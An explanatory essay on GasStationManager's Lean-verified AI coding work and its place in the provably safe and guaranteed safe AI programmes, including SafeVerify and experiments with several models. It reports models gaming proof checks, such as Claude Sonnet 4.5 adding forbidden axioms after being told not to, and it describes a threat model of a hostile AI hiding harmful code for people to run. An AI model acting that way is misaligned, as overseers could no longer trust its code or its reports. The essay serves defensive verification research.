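# GasStationManager's Lean-verified code and the programmes for provably safe and guaranteed safe AI

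## What provably safe AI and guaranteed safe AI propose, and the place of verified software in them

GasStationManager is the pseudonym of an independent researcher who wants AI systems to deliver each program with a proof, written in the language Lean, that the program does what its human owner specified. GasStationManager made this case in *Towards Safe and Hallucination-Free Coding AIs*, presented in September 2025 at the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly online series that shares its name with a 2024 research framework. That framework and the earlier "provably safe AI" proposal of 2023 both rely on software that comes with a proof, but they also require much more.

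### Specifications, proofs and proof checkers

A formal specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do, but not how. *Hallucination Detection and Recovery* (GasStationManager, 2025) gives a small example for a program that predicts the result of a vote. The program receives three numbers: x people who will certainly vote up, y who will certainly vote down, and z whose votes are unknown. It must answer "+" if the upvotes are sure to win, "-" if the downvotes are, "0" if a tie is certain and "?" otherwise. The Lean condition for "+" is that x + k is greater than y + (z − k) for every whole number k from 0 to z, where k is how many of the unknown votes are upvotes. Three similar clauses cover the other answers.

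A proof that a program meets this specification is a chain of logical steps showing that the program's answer is right for all x, y and z. Testing checks only particular triples. The original puzzle caps each number at 100, which leaves 1,030,301 triples, and a computer could test them all. The Lean version has no cap, so tests can't cover every triple and a proof is needed to show that the program is always right.

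A proof checker is a program that reads a finished proof and accepts or rejects it. Lean's checker is its kernel, a small part of the system that tests each step against the rules of the logic. Verified code is code that comes with a proof the checker has accepted, and some of it is already in commercial use. One example on Lean's own site is SampCert, which generates the random noise that protects individuals in published statistics (Lean, 2026). Verifying it took more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof, and Amazon uses it in a cloud service for sharing data.

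Finding a proof takes far more work than checking one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, treat a proof as a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the permitted length. A checker has to read only one string. Metamath, another system for formal mathematics, has a checker of about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. The search gets easier if the proof can be split into separate pieces. If a proof of length 2n takes on the order of 2^(2n) attempts, two separate pieces of length n take 2^n + 2^n. For n = 20, that is about two million attempts instead of a trillion. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to do the splitting, much as good programmers convince themselves that each function is right and then that the functions fit together.

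Because the proof-writer is not trusted, much depends on the checker. In *Progress Report #1*, GasStationManager (2024) called a checker that resists "jailbreaking" foundational to their project. Lean's developers had already shown them ways to trick an early version.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's plan

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, want AI safety to hold up against an adversary. Much AI safety work tunes a neural network so that its behaviour fits human preferences better. They consider this valuable but inadequate, because anyone can retrain an open model to do harm, and because tuning that only weakens a bad behaviour leaves prompts that bring it back. People don't have to trust whoever wrote a valid proof, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. An AI with unknown or hostile motives can therefore write both the code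 and the proof, as long as people understand the specification and the checker.

They also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that, because real computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can fail in some way, and a powerful enough AI may find it. The theorem gives neither the length of the proof nor a practical way to find it, which is why the plan relies so heavily on AI that proves theorems.

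The plan centres on proof-carrying code, which is software that contains a formal proof that it meets a specification. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Producing such code means discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro note that machine learning already beat people at discovering algorithms for many tasks, though it left the results inside networks that nobody could read. They want people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI. In 2023, the hard part was generating the code and the proof. People had done both for a few whole systems, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, with what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort". The plan needs AI to do the same quickly and in bulk.

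The proposal relies on hardware for enforcement. A provably compliant chip would run only programs that have a proof of meeting the chip's specification, and the law would require makers of powerful hardware to build it this way. Provable contracts would extend this to physical actions. Secure hardware in a drone or a DNA synthesiser would check that certain conditions hold before the machine does anything, much as a "smart contract" on a blockchain releases money only when its terms are met. Meta-contracts would set the rules for changing the contracts, such as a voting procedure. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist plot to release an engineered virus, and describe a check at every stage. The AI that designs molecules would not produce the design without a proof that it was safe for humans, data-centre chips would not run an AI without a safety certificate, the synthesis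 machine would not make the DNA, and the drones would not fly.

They expect the powerful systems that people finally deploy to be ordinary verified programs rather than neural networks, a claim they themselves call controversial. Their reason is that the insides of a language model look "far too messy" to verify easily. They argue that a network's advantage lies in learning, because its parameters can be improved in small continuous steps, while a search through all possible Python programs can't proceed this way. Once training is over, the network is one of many ways to run an algorithm, and they think a conventional program could replace it without loss. An AI could write that program directly, or a second AI could use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to translate what the trained network had learned into code.

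Tegmark (2023) described a small demonstration of this translation in a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool analysed the network and wrote out its method in Python. They then proved in Dafny, a language built for verification, that the method adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark called it a toy example. Addition is also an unusually easy case, because everyone knew the right specification beforehand.

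Only part of the plan is a software problem. Proof-carrying code and the operating system that would check proofs before running anything are entirely software. Extraction ends in software, but it depends on progress in reading neural networks. The chips and contracts raise problems beyond software. Tegmark and Omohundro's list of open challenges includes formal models of tampering, sensors whose readings one can prove valid, and a theory of how far a physical device may stray from its mathematical description. Somebody also has to decide what the contracts should permit, which Tegmark and Omohundro describe as enormous work in social design.

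They want to start with requirements that are easier to formalise. Nobody can yet formalise "don't drive humanity extinct", they point out, but it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Verified login systems, blockchains, privacy protocols and control software for critical infrastructure would be useful in themselves, and building them would give practice for the harder task.

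### The 2024 framework

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, tried to identify what several such plans had in common. They count provably safe AI as one of seven central examples of a wider family. They argue that current testing can find failures but cannot bound the ones it misses. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They would prefer AI to become safer the way bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

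A guaranteed safe AI system, by their definition, has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the outside world. The safety specification describes mathematically which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

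The example of DNA screening shows how the world model, specification and verifier work together. An AI proposes to synthesise a sequence. The world model relates molecular structure to disease and predicts what the molecule could do to people. The specification sets the limit on harm in terms defined by that model. The verifier uses the proposal, the model and the limit to try to establish that the risk stays below the limit. It may return a full proof, a bound on the probability of failure or, in harder cases, an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computing time. In operation, a monitor should also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup system when they diverge.

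The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to represent its own uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities. Some is "Knightian", meaning that nobody can put a sensible probability on it, and there the model should allow for a whole set of possibilities. For example, the model can list a range of things a person might do, without predicting which, and the verifier must then show that the specification is met for all of them. They also calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification over n steps in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. This lends some support to their suggestion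 that an AI should run for a limited period and then shut down or go into a safe mode unless a fresh verification succeeds.

For each component they give a graded scale, ordered by how much safety an approach would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none; the specification has to hold in every possible world |
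| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 3: property-based tests, which fill a template with many generated cases | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. A machine-checked proof is at Level 9, even if no human could follow it, since people need to understand only the checker. A Lean-verified program therefore ranks very high on verification, but its specification usually covers some limited property, which puts it around Level 3 on the specification scale. A program like the vote predictor has no world model and needs none, because its specification only relates inputs to outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model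 one can verify only such relations, while safety often depends on outcomes, such as whether somebody gets hurt.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" discusses software only briefly, although its whole scheme would depend heavily on it. Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, gets one paragraph in a survey of related work. Replacing neural networks with verifiable code gets another short paragraph, which refers back to Tegmark and Omohundro. Most of the detail is in two of the eight worked examples. In one, an AI translates code from C to Rust, and the specification requires that the new program be equivalent to the old and free of certain classes of security hole. The world model is just a set of permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. In the other, an AI "software engineer" works out what an old program was for, settles the specification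 with the people who depend on it, and writes a verified replacement. The world model in that example is the process of inferring the old code's purpose, which hardly fits the paper's definition of the term. The three-part framework was designed for machines that act in the world, and it only partly fits software on its own.

Dalrymple and colleagues say more about who would do the proving. Strong verification takes scarce expert labour even for simple programs, so they propose training an AI to do it in a restricted environment, where it interacts only with a theorem prover and sees only mathematics and computer science. One model would translate informal mathematics into formal statements (autoformalization), another would try to prove them, and each success would become training data for both. They argue that an AI trained this way would learn little about the outside world and have few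 means of affecting it.

They also expect "quick partial successes", such as provable cybersecurity or a remote off-switch, which would be useful and may be feasible even if the most ambitious versions of the framework are not.

### Verified software as the early piece

In August 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro, two of the seventeen, proposed an order for this work in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*. They put software first, arguing that AI was becoming proficient at proving theorems and generating correct code. They wrote that hardware would be a much larger undertaking, and that money, voting and contracts would also need rebuilding. Omohundro said in an online discussion that summer that the plan required no new physics, mathematics or AI capabilities, only further progress in theorem proving, verified software synthesis and autoformalization.

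Goldhaber and Omohundro describe a potential positive scenario, without assigning it a probability. In 2025, people who see the potential fine-tune Llama 4, then a forthcoming open model from Meta, to generate verified software and hardware. The model spreads. Organisations give it their existing code and documentation and get back fast, provably correct replacements, and the world's software vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear". Chipmakers use it to design secure chips, new cryptography follows, and eventually GPUs run only AI systems that meet agreed constraints. This had not happened by the end of 2025. In November of that year, by Tegmark's own figures, AI still failed on many benchmark tasks that required verified code.

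Their practical advice depends less on the date. They say a team might spend a year building a safe control system for an industrial process, when a tool two years away could generate a verified one from its requirements in an afternoon. They therefore recommend preparing what the future tool will need. Their fourteen projects include better methods for writing specifications, a library of reusable specifications that can be combined, and translation between formal languages, so that a programmer in Dafny can use theorems proved in Lean. Other projects are physical, such as a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick. They also expected demand to arrive suddenly, after an AI-powered attack on a power grid or a financial system, and wanted designs ready beforehand.

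Tegmark's later version puts even more weight on code. In a November talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, like his earlier one, Tegmark (2025) urged developers to stop assuming that they will deploy their most powerful neural networks. Instead, he proposed, the networks should learn new algorithms and then export them as verified software. In this method, which he calls vericoding, a person writes the formal specification, an AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker confirms the proof. Tegmark said that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio found a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to code it up and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer. Tegmark's group was applying the approach to the messaging app Signal.

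In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro had raised a worry that applies to this idea. Turning one's own unspoken knowledge into code may take at least human-level intelligence, so an AI might become able to explain itself only once it was already dangerous. Tegmark conjectured in response that cats cannot code, people can write down a modest fraction of what they know, and this fraction should keep growing as systems approach superintelligence. If he is right, the most capable networks would be the easiest to replace. But he gave no measurement of that fraction, and the success rates in his talk are for a different skill, writing verified code to a specification that someone else has supplied.

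GasStationManager works on that skill, and had released a demo in July of the same year (*Provably-Correct Vibe Coding*, 2025) that divides the work as Tegmark describes: a person supplies a specification in Lean, a language model writes the code and the proof, and a separate tool checks the result. The demo uses the neural network to write the code, whereas Tegmark also wants the verified code to replace the network.

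## GasStationManager's case for requiring a Lean proof with AI-written code

The demo came out of a plan from eight months earlier. *A Proposal for Safe and Hallucination-free Coding AI* (GasStationManager, 2024) called for an open-source collaboration to build safe coding AIs that have superhuman ability and do not hallucinate. GasStationManager announced the essay on the Lean community's online forum in November 2024, and it was on the reading list for their seminar talk in September 2025.

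### Why ask for a proof

In the talk, GasStationManager noted that language models already write software for professionals and amateurs. GasStationManager argued that if a superhuman AI ever had malicious intent towards humanity, its easiest and most effective attack would be to write harmful code that looked ordinary and persuade people to run it.

The abstract does not compare this attack with any other, so "easiest" is a judgement. But the case for proofs depends only on the attack being easy. People who ask an AI for a program already intend to run it, so the AI would not have to break into anything. Few of them could find a flaw that a far more capable AI had hidden.

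GasStationManager proposes requiring a machine-checkable proof with all AI-written code. As in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, people then don't have to trust the code's author, but they do need a good specification. The vote predictor's specification allows exactly one answer for each combination of x, y and z, so even a hostile author can't make a proven program return anything else. If the specification had required only that the program return one of the four symbols, a program that always returned "+" would have passed with a valid proof.

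### Safer code and better coders

In January 2025, GasStationManager separated the proposal's two claims. The first, about safety, is that verified code is desirable because it gives strong guarantees. The second, about ability, is that feedback from Lean can help an AI stop hallucinating and so make it a better programmer. Either claim could be true without the other. An AI might learn to prove everything it writes without writing better code, or Lean might help it find bugs even if nobody finishes a proof.

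GasStationManager expects Lean to improve a model's ability in two ways. During training, the model would learn from verified algorithms and their proofs, then move on to harder material. While working on a task, it would use Lean to catch its own errors. Most of GasStationManager's work has gone into catching errors, partly because, as they wrote in July 2025, they had neither the budget nor the expertise for large-scale training. They still expected coding AIs to need reinforcement learning eventually, perhaps like that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing itself, but they first wanted to know what kind of search works for code.

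Catching an error is only useful if the AI can tell where it is. GasStationManager (2025) calls this a problem of credit assignment and argues that frequent, immediate feedback makes it easier. A failed proof is poor feedback because the code may be wrong or the AI may be bad at proving, whereas a counterexample shows that the code is wrong. GasStationManager therefore wants the AI to test each part of a program before it tries to prove anything.

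Their worked example is alpha-beta pruning, a method that lets a chess program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. The function takes a game position and two bounds, alpha and beta. It returns either the exact value of the position or only that the value is at most alpha or at least beta. In the Lean version, each kind of answer must include a proof that it is true of that position. This style, programming with dependent types, puts the specification into the type of the answer, so a finished program that passes Lean's type check is correct.

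The programmer first leaves the proofs blank, using Lean's placeholder "sorry", and tests the statement each one should prove. In one of GasStationManager's tests, the unfinished code gives an upper bound of −2 for a position whose true value is −1. The test fails at the faulty branch, so the programmer knows which part to fix. The programmer starts writing proofs only when the tests stop finding errors, and by then each statement left to prove is fairly small and probably true.

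GasStationManager also had a strategic reason to work on coding ability first. In early 2025, AI was worse at proving code correct than at writing correct code. GasStationManager worried that if this continued, people would choose a tool that claimed to solve more problems over one that verified its answers, leaving little demand for proofs. But if specifications and Lean also made AI better at coding, developers would have a commercial reason to adopt them, and the incentive to build stronger coding AI would also encourage safer coding AI.

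The weakness of this strategy is that the tests need a specification but not a finished proof, so a company that only wants fewer bugs can stop when the tests pass. That may be good enough against honest mistakes, but a hostile author could make the program fail only on a rare input that random tests are unlikely to hit. If the approach makes AI better at coding, it would therefore give people a reason to write specifications, but a weaker reason to insist on proofs. GasStationManager would presumably reply that most of the work is done by then, since they describe the tested program as more than halfway to a proof of correctness.

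### Why humans should own the specification

When GasStationManager showed the demo on the Lean forum, another member pointed them to Clover, a 2023 paper, and described its approach as generating code, specification and documentation together. GasStationManager broadly agreed with Clover's goals but, motivated largely by AI safety, thought humans should "own" the specification, meaning that people should at least be closely involved in creating it and should take final responsibility for it.

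An AI that writes both the specification and the code can choose a specification that harmful code meets, such as the loose version of the vote predictor's specification, and Lean's checker cannot detect this. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods as a way to oversee AI, reaches a similar view using an example from mathematics. It discusses an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture in geometry, announced in May 2026, and argues that informal expert review will not keep up with superhuman arguments. If those arguments were formalized in a language like Lean, people would only have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

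Ownership of the specification still allows an AI to draft it. One of the projects in the 2024 essay has a language model translate programming problems from English into Lean, mainly to produce training data. These translations are hard to check without having an expert read each one. *FormalizeWithTest*, GasStationManager's prototype, uses the example inputs and outputs that come with many programming problems. For a function that adds two numbers, an example might have inputs 2 and 3 and output 5. The tool puts these numbers into the formal condition and tries to prove or disprove that they satisfy it, so nobody has to write the function itself.

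In a first trial on 30 fairly easy contest problems, Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 17 specifications without syntax errors. Ten matched all their examples and one contradicted an example. The prover could not determine whether the other six matched theirs.

The check can find a specification that forbids a right answer but not one that permits wrong answers, because all the examples are of right answers. A specification that accepted any number as the sum of 2 and 3 would pass. Examples of wrong answers that the specification should reject would help, but somebody still has to decide what counts as wrong. GasStationManager also recommends debugging a specification while writing it, by generating sample inputs and looking at how the specification evaluates them. A proof that the code meets the specification cannot reveal bugs in the specification.

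### Objections on the Lean forum

The essay had a mixed reception. Within hours Shreyas Srinivas, a forum member, objected that it contained nothing the community did not already know, and that researchers had been attempting the same thing in conference papers for three years. Srinivas also asked for a proper survey of that work, including older program synthesis research that does not use AI. GasStationManager replied that they were not claiming novelty in this sense. They thought it was obvious that the direction was promising and that the main obstacle was the scarcity of verified code for an AI to learn from. Their contribution was to suggest that the community create the data together, at least for open-source AI.

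Srinivas then objected that companies that train and sell models gain far more than the people whose work becomes training data, and cited what had happened to artists. Srinivas said free access to the resulting models would not be enough, because they are expensive to run. Before Lean users contributed anything, Srinivas wanted clear and proportionate compensation, including at least guaranteed investment in theorem-proving research and mathematics. GasStationManager suggested that contributors could choose a licence that bars commercial use, or that somebody could pay bounties for solutions. Srinivas answered that recent experience gave little reason to trust model owners to act in good faith.

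An old idea can be a good one, so the objection about novelty does not weaken the argument. The plan relied on volunteers to supply the data, so the objection about payment does affect it. Others on the forum doubted that it needed so many volunteers. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that people were thinking about generating training data artificially, though he knew of nothing public, and another member did not expect the plan to need a huge amount of data. GasStationManager's later work depends less on donated data, since LeanTool and the testing methods help models that others have already trained. Srinivas also pointed out that most useful programs have to read files or send messages, which are harder to reason about in Lean than pure calculation.

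### From specification to accepted code

In the demo, the user starts a task by writing a Lean file. The file gives a function's name, its input and output types, the condition its output must meet, and a theorem stating that the function always meets this condition. The user leaves the function's body and the theorem's proof as "sorry". Users can also take a ready-made task from Code with Proofs: the Arena, a website GasStationManager built to crowdsource data. People post programming challenges there with Lean specifications and submit solutions with proofs.

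The user then picks a language model to fill in the blanks. The model uses LeanTool, a program that lets it run Lean, read the result and revise its draft many times before submitting it. According to the *LeanTool* documentation, models often got Lean's syntax wrong because the language had changed so quickly, and this feedback gives them a chance to correct their mistakes. LeanTool also shows the model what remains to be proved at each "sorry", and its instructions encourage the model to use Lean's own commands for finding useful theorems. In the demo, LeanTool also supports property-based testing.

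Lean's users can change its notation or add their own assumptions, so a submission that Lean accepts may contain a valid proof of something other than what the user asked. After Lean's developers showed that the Arena had this problem, GasStationManager turned the checking into a separate tool, SafeVerify. They did this with TheoremMarketplace, a blockchain project that pays bounties for proofs and needed the same protection.

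SafeVerify compares the user's file with the AI's, after Lean has compiled both. The *SafeVerify* documentation lists these checks:

- Lean's kernel must accept every definition and theorem in both files a second time.
- Everything in the user's file must appear in the submission with the same name and the same type, which for a theorem means the same statement.
- The submission may not alter definitions that the user had already completed. Only those that depended on a "sorry" may change.
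- The proofs may use Lean's three standard axioms and no others.
- The user can also rule out functions that Lean has not shown to finish, since a program stuck in an endless loop never gives a wrong answer.

If everything passes, the user receives code with a proof that it meets the specification. Otherwise, SafeVerify reports which item failed and why. It does not recheck files that the submission imports. According to the documentation, users are also responsible for some precautions, such as compiling untrusted files in an isolated environment.

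Most of SafeVerify's known users are mathematicians and people who test AI on mathematics. It has verified some submissions to the official leaderboard of PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics competition. GasStationManager maintains versions of it that can check published proofs from several AI provers, including DeepSeek's and ByteDance's. In *Checking large AI generated projects*, Rute (2025) thought it "really ahead of any official Lean tool" for checking AI proofs automatically, but regretted that it handled only single files. Lean's developers have since released a similar tool, Comparator, and Lean's own leaderboard for AI provers requires solutions to pass it.

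In a test reported in December 2025, the extra checks rejected about 15% of the solutions that Lean had compiled. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 a sample of 300 mathematical problems. Lean compiled 139 of its solutions with no blanks, and SafeVerify rejected 21 of those. Few of the 21 look like attempts to cheat. Across the models Patel tried, most failures came from a Lean command that settles a question by running compiled code instead of building a proof that the kernel can check. Some uses were harmless, as when a model computed the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92. In another case the model "proved" a competition problem by having the computer count every possibility. Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally added axioms after Patel had told it not to.

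### The workflow in the terms of the 2024 framework

One can match GasStationManager's workflow to the framework's world model, safety specification and verifier, though some fit better than others. The abstract of GasStationManager's talk does not mention these components.

The verifier is the easiest to match. It is Lean's kernel, plus SafeVerify, which makes sure that the kernel has checked the right theorem. Programmers have independently written several other kernels, including two in Rust and one in Lean itself, and Lean runs a site that hosts them. Checking a proof with several of them reduces the reliance on any one, because an error in one kernel would let a false proof through only if the others shared it. People also have to trust SafeVerify.

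In GasStationManager's workflow, the Lean theorem acts as the safety specification, and whoever wants the program decides what it requires. Dalrymple and colleagues instead want the specification to express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. Leaving the decision to the person who wants the program is fine for a sorting routine, but it would not be enough for software that runs a power grid, where many other people have a stake in what the specification permits.

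The world model is the hardest to find. The nearest thing to one is the meaning Lean gives to programs, which determines what a function returns for each input. It covers only the program and its data, whereas even the framework's C-to-Rust example included an attacker and limits on inputs in its world model. A Lean theorem can include such limits, as the alpha-beta function does for its two bounds, but it includes an attacker only if somebody writes one in.

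A more generous reading would put such a theorem at the top of the framework's scale for world models, where a specification has to hold in every possible world. The vote predictor's theorem does hold whatever the world is like, as long as the computer runs the program as Lean defines it, but only because the theorem describes nothing outside the program. Lean can prove that a program for calculating drug doses follows the formula its owner wrote down, but proving that the dose will not hurt the patient would require adding a model of the patient.

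## How well AI can write code and prove it correct

Requiring proofs is practical only if AI can produce them at a reasonable cost. Models were still poor at proofs in January 2025, so GasStationManager started with the easier question of whether a specification can help a model find mistakes in its own program.

### The vote predictor

GasStationManager took ten contest problems that already had Lean specifications and gave Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 the English description of each, but not the specification. GasStationManager then dropped the problems that every model solved and those for which no model wrote syntactically valid Lean. One problem remained, the vote predictor, on which DeepSeek v3 had failed one of four tests.

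DeepSeek's program works out the fewest and the most votes each side could get. Upvotes range from x to x + z and downvotes from y to y + z. The program then applies these rules in order:

1. If x is greater than y + z, return "+".
2. If y is greater than x + z, return "-".
3. If x = y and x + z = y + z, return "0".
4. Otherwise, return "?".

Rule 3 is wrong. Suppose x, y and z are all 1. Both sides range from 1 to 2, so the program returns "0" for a certain tie. But the one unknown voter has to vote one way or the other:

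| Unknown votes that go up (k) | Upvotes (x + k) | Downvotes (y + z − k) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | "-" |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | "+" |

The specification allows "0" only if x + k equals y + (z − k) for every k from 0 to z, and here the two sides are never equal. It requires "?" when different values of k give different results, so "?" is the only right answer. The program wrongly compares the two ranges as if the totals could vary separately, but each unknown vote adds to only one of them. Its answer is wrong whenever x = y and z is above 0, and right otherwise.

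GasStationManager looked for the error with property-based testing, which runs a program on many generated inputs and checks each output against a stated property. Lean's library for this, Plausible, could not check the specification directly because the specification contains statements about every k, so GasStationManager used it only to generate inputs. A separate script ran the program on each input and tried to prove or disprove that the output met the specification. Of 100 outputs, the script proved 83 right and 17 wrong.

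Finding this error depended heavily on the choice of inputs. The failures were all on small numbers, such as (3, 3, 1) and (4, 4, 8), and numbers drawn from a small range are often equal by chance. If the generator had drawn evenly from 0 to 100, the range in the original puzzle, only about 1% of inputs would have exposed the error, and a run of 100 tests would have missed it more than a third of the time.

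GasStationManager showed DeepSeek the 17 failures along with the specification and its old program. DeepSeek changed rule 3 to require x = y and z = 0, which fixes the program for all inputs. In a separate attempt, GasStationManager gave DeepSeek the specification and the program but not the failures, asked it to review the code, and suggested trying some numbers. This time DeepSeek defended its program, arguing that if x = y, then x + k must equal y + (z − k), which is true only when k is half of z.

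DeepSeek had the specification both times, so it seems to have fixed its mistake because it saw the counterexamples. GPT-4o made the same mistake in a later run and also fixed it after seeing the failures. Still, this is one easy problem, which GasStationManager picked because a model had failed it.

In one of two further cases from GasStationManager, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to write a program that fills a square table so that every row and column adds up to the same number. Its program failed on 37 of 68 valid inputs, but it found a correct method once it saw the failures. In the other, GPT-4o had to write a program that finds the inverse of a number modulo a prime. When Plausible found a counterexample, GPT-4o accepted that its answer was wrong and looked into possible causes, but couldn't fix it. OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the same failed attempt, each produced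 a correct program.

### A larger test on FVAPPS

In February 2025, GasStationManager tried the method on a much larger scale in *Hallucination Detection on FVAPPS*. FVAPPS, by Quinn Dougherty and Ronak Mehta, is a set of 4,715 programming problems with theorems in Lean. GasStationManager used 869 problems from the part that Dougherty and Mehta had checked most carefully. The models again wrote their programs without seeing the theorems, and hidden tests identified the incorrect programs.

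GPT-4o attempted 391 problems before GasStationManager stopped the run because of the cost. The model produced 60 programs that ran but failed the hidden tests, and Plausible found counterexamples for 37 of them. DeepSeek v3 attempted 783 problems and produced 65 wrong programs. GasStationManager tested 58 of these with Plausible, which found counterexamples for 29, and then stopped because the programs were taking too long to run.

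Some of these were clear successes. In one problem, a crew repairs a road in weather that alternates between good and bad days, and it must repair at least half the road in good weather. GPT-4o's program also counted bad days that came after the crew had finished. For a road one unit long, it returned two days instead of one, which violated one of the theorems.

The specifications were not reliable enough to treat the totals as detection rates of 62% and 50%. A language model wrote the theorems, and some did not match the problem. One problem asks how many diagonal moves a walker can make on the way to a point with positive coordinates, but its theorems also require the answer to stay the same when a coordinate becomes negative. GPT-4o's program was wrong for other reasons, but the counterexample used a negative coordinate, which the problem never allows. This counts as one of the 37 detections,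 although Plausible had not found the actual error and a correct program could have failed the same theorem.

Other theorems were too weak. One problem is to find the length of the longest sequence of letters that appears, in order, in one string of a list but in none of the others, or to return −1 if there isn't one. For the list "aaa", "aaa", "aa", the answer is −1, because anything in one copy of "aaa" is also in the other. DeepSeek's program ignored exact duplicates and returned 3. The theorems required only that the answer be −1 or at least 0, that it not exceed the length of the longest string, and that it equal the string's length if the list has only one string. The wrong answer meets these conditions, so testing against them would not have found the error.

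The experiment also did not measure a false-alarm rate, because GasStationManager ran the check only on programs that had already failed the hidden tests. The problems were fairly easy, since Dougherty and Mehta had kept only those that Claude Sonnet 3.5 could solve. The experiment does show that even incomplete specifications can expose many errors, and that the quality of the specifications limits how many.

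### From tests to a finished proof

Neither experiment required a model to write a complete proof. GasStationManager tried that next with alpha-beta pruning, a method for skipping irrelevant moves in a game. They chose this algorithm because models know it but tend to mix up two ways of writing it. In the first, one player maximises the score and the other minimises it. In the second, both players maximise and the score's sign flips each turn.

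GasStationManager (2025) first gave the task to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which wrote the whole function at once with the proofs left blank. Only about ten test inputs fitted into the two minutes the tool allowed, and the program passed them all. GasStationManager then tried to fill in the proofs by hand, got stuck, and realised that the code was wrong. A longer run of 200 inputs found one failure. At that rate, ten inputs would catch the bug only about one time in twenty. Claude could not repair the program. Some of its suggestions would have met the specification, but only by calling the slow search that alpha-beta is meant to replace.

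GasStationManager (2025) required Gemini 2.5 Pro to work in small steps, with tests after each one. Gemini flipped a sign in the wrong place but corrected it after a test failed. Its final program passed 200 tests, and GasStationManager confirmed by hand that it was essentially correct, but Gemini made no progress on the proofs.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 finished both the program and the proof. When Opus could not complete a proof, it went back to an informal argument, found that this also failed, and concluded that the code had a bug. GasStationManager had not expected models to learn this much from a failed proof yet. GasStationManager also added a feature to LeanTool to help tell whether the code or the prover is at fault. If LeanTool's automatic prover cannot prove a statement, it tries to prove the opposite. If it succeeds, the code or the plan for the proof is wrong.

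These are single runs on one well-known algorithm, with a person guiding the models. All the models in GasStationManager's experiments are also much weaker than the best current ones. The trials are better evidence of how feedback from Lean can help than of how good AI is at this work today.

### Vericoding benchmarks

Tegmark and colleagues built a broader benchmark for vericoding in 2025. Models available at the time solved 27% of the Lean tasks, 44% of the Rust tasks and 82% of the Dafny tasks.

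Much of the gap probably comes from how the languages handle proofs. Dafny and Verus, a tool that checks Rust code, pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, so the model mainly has to supply hints. In Lean, the model has to write more of the proof itself, although Lean has commands that can finish simple steps. The tasks also differed across the three languages, so the figures don't measure the effect of the language alone. Lean's low figure is the relevant one for GasStationManager, who chose Lean partly for its small and trustworthy checker.

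That figure depends heavily on how the model is used. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran part of the Lean benchmark and found that models did far better when they could revise their attempts repeatedly and search Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Search might help because, as GasStationManager noticed in 2025, models could often give the mathematical argument but not Mathlib's name for the theorem they needed. One model identified that a lemma followed from Bernoulli's inequality, but it couldn't find the inequality in the library and failed to prove the lemma from scratch. With a search tool, Claude proved the lemma in a few lines.

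AI has since proved larger programs correct. According to Lean, by June 2026 a general-purpose AI had converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the result correct. But Yao wrote in May that verified code was still too expensive for most production software.

category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an idea of how fast the cost may be changing. In July 2025, its engineers spent four person-weeks proving that every transaction their blockchain design accepted could pay its fee. They used Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and did the work by hand because AI agents were not yet much help. They later wrote that they would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of it. This is an expert guess rather than a measurement, and the proof was about a model of the system, not its actual code.

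### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

The largest project so far started from software that people already use. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the usual defences are no longer enough. Proofs could offer a stronger defence, but until recently they took experts years.

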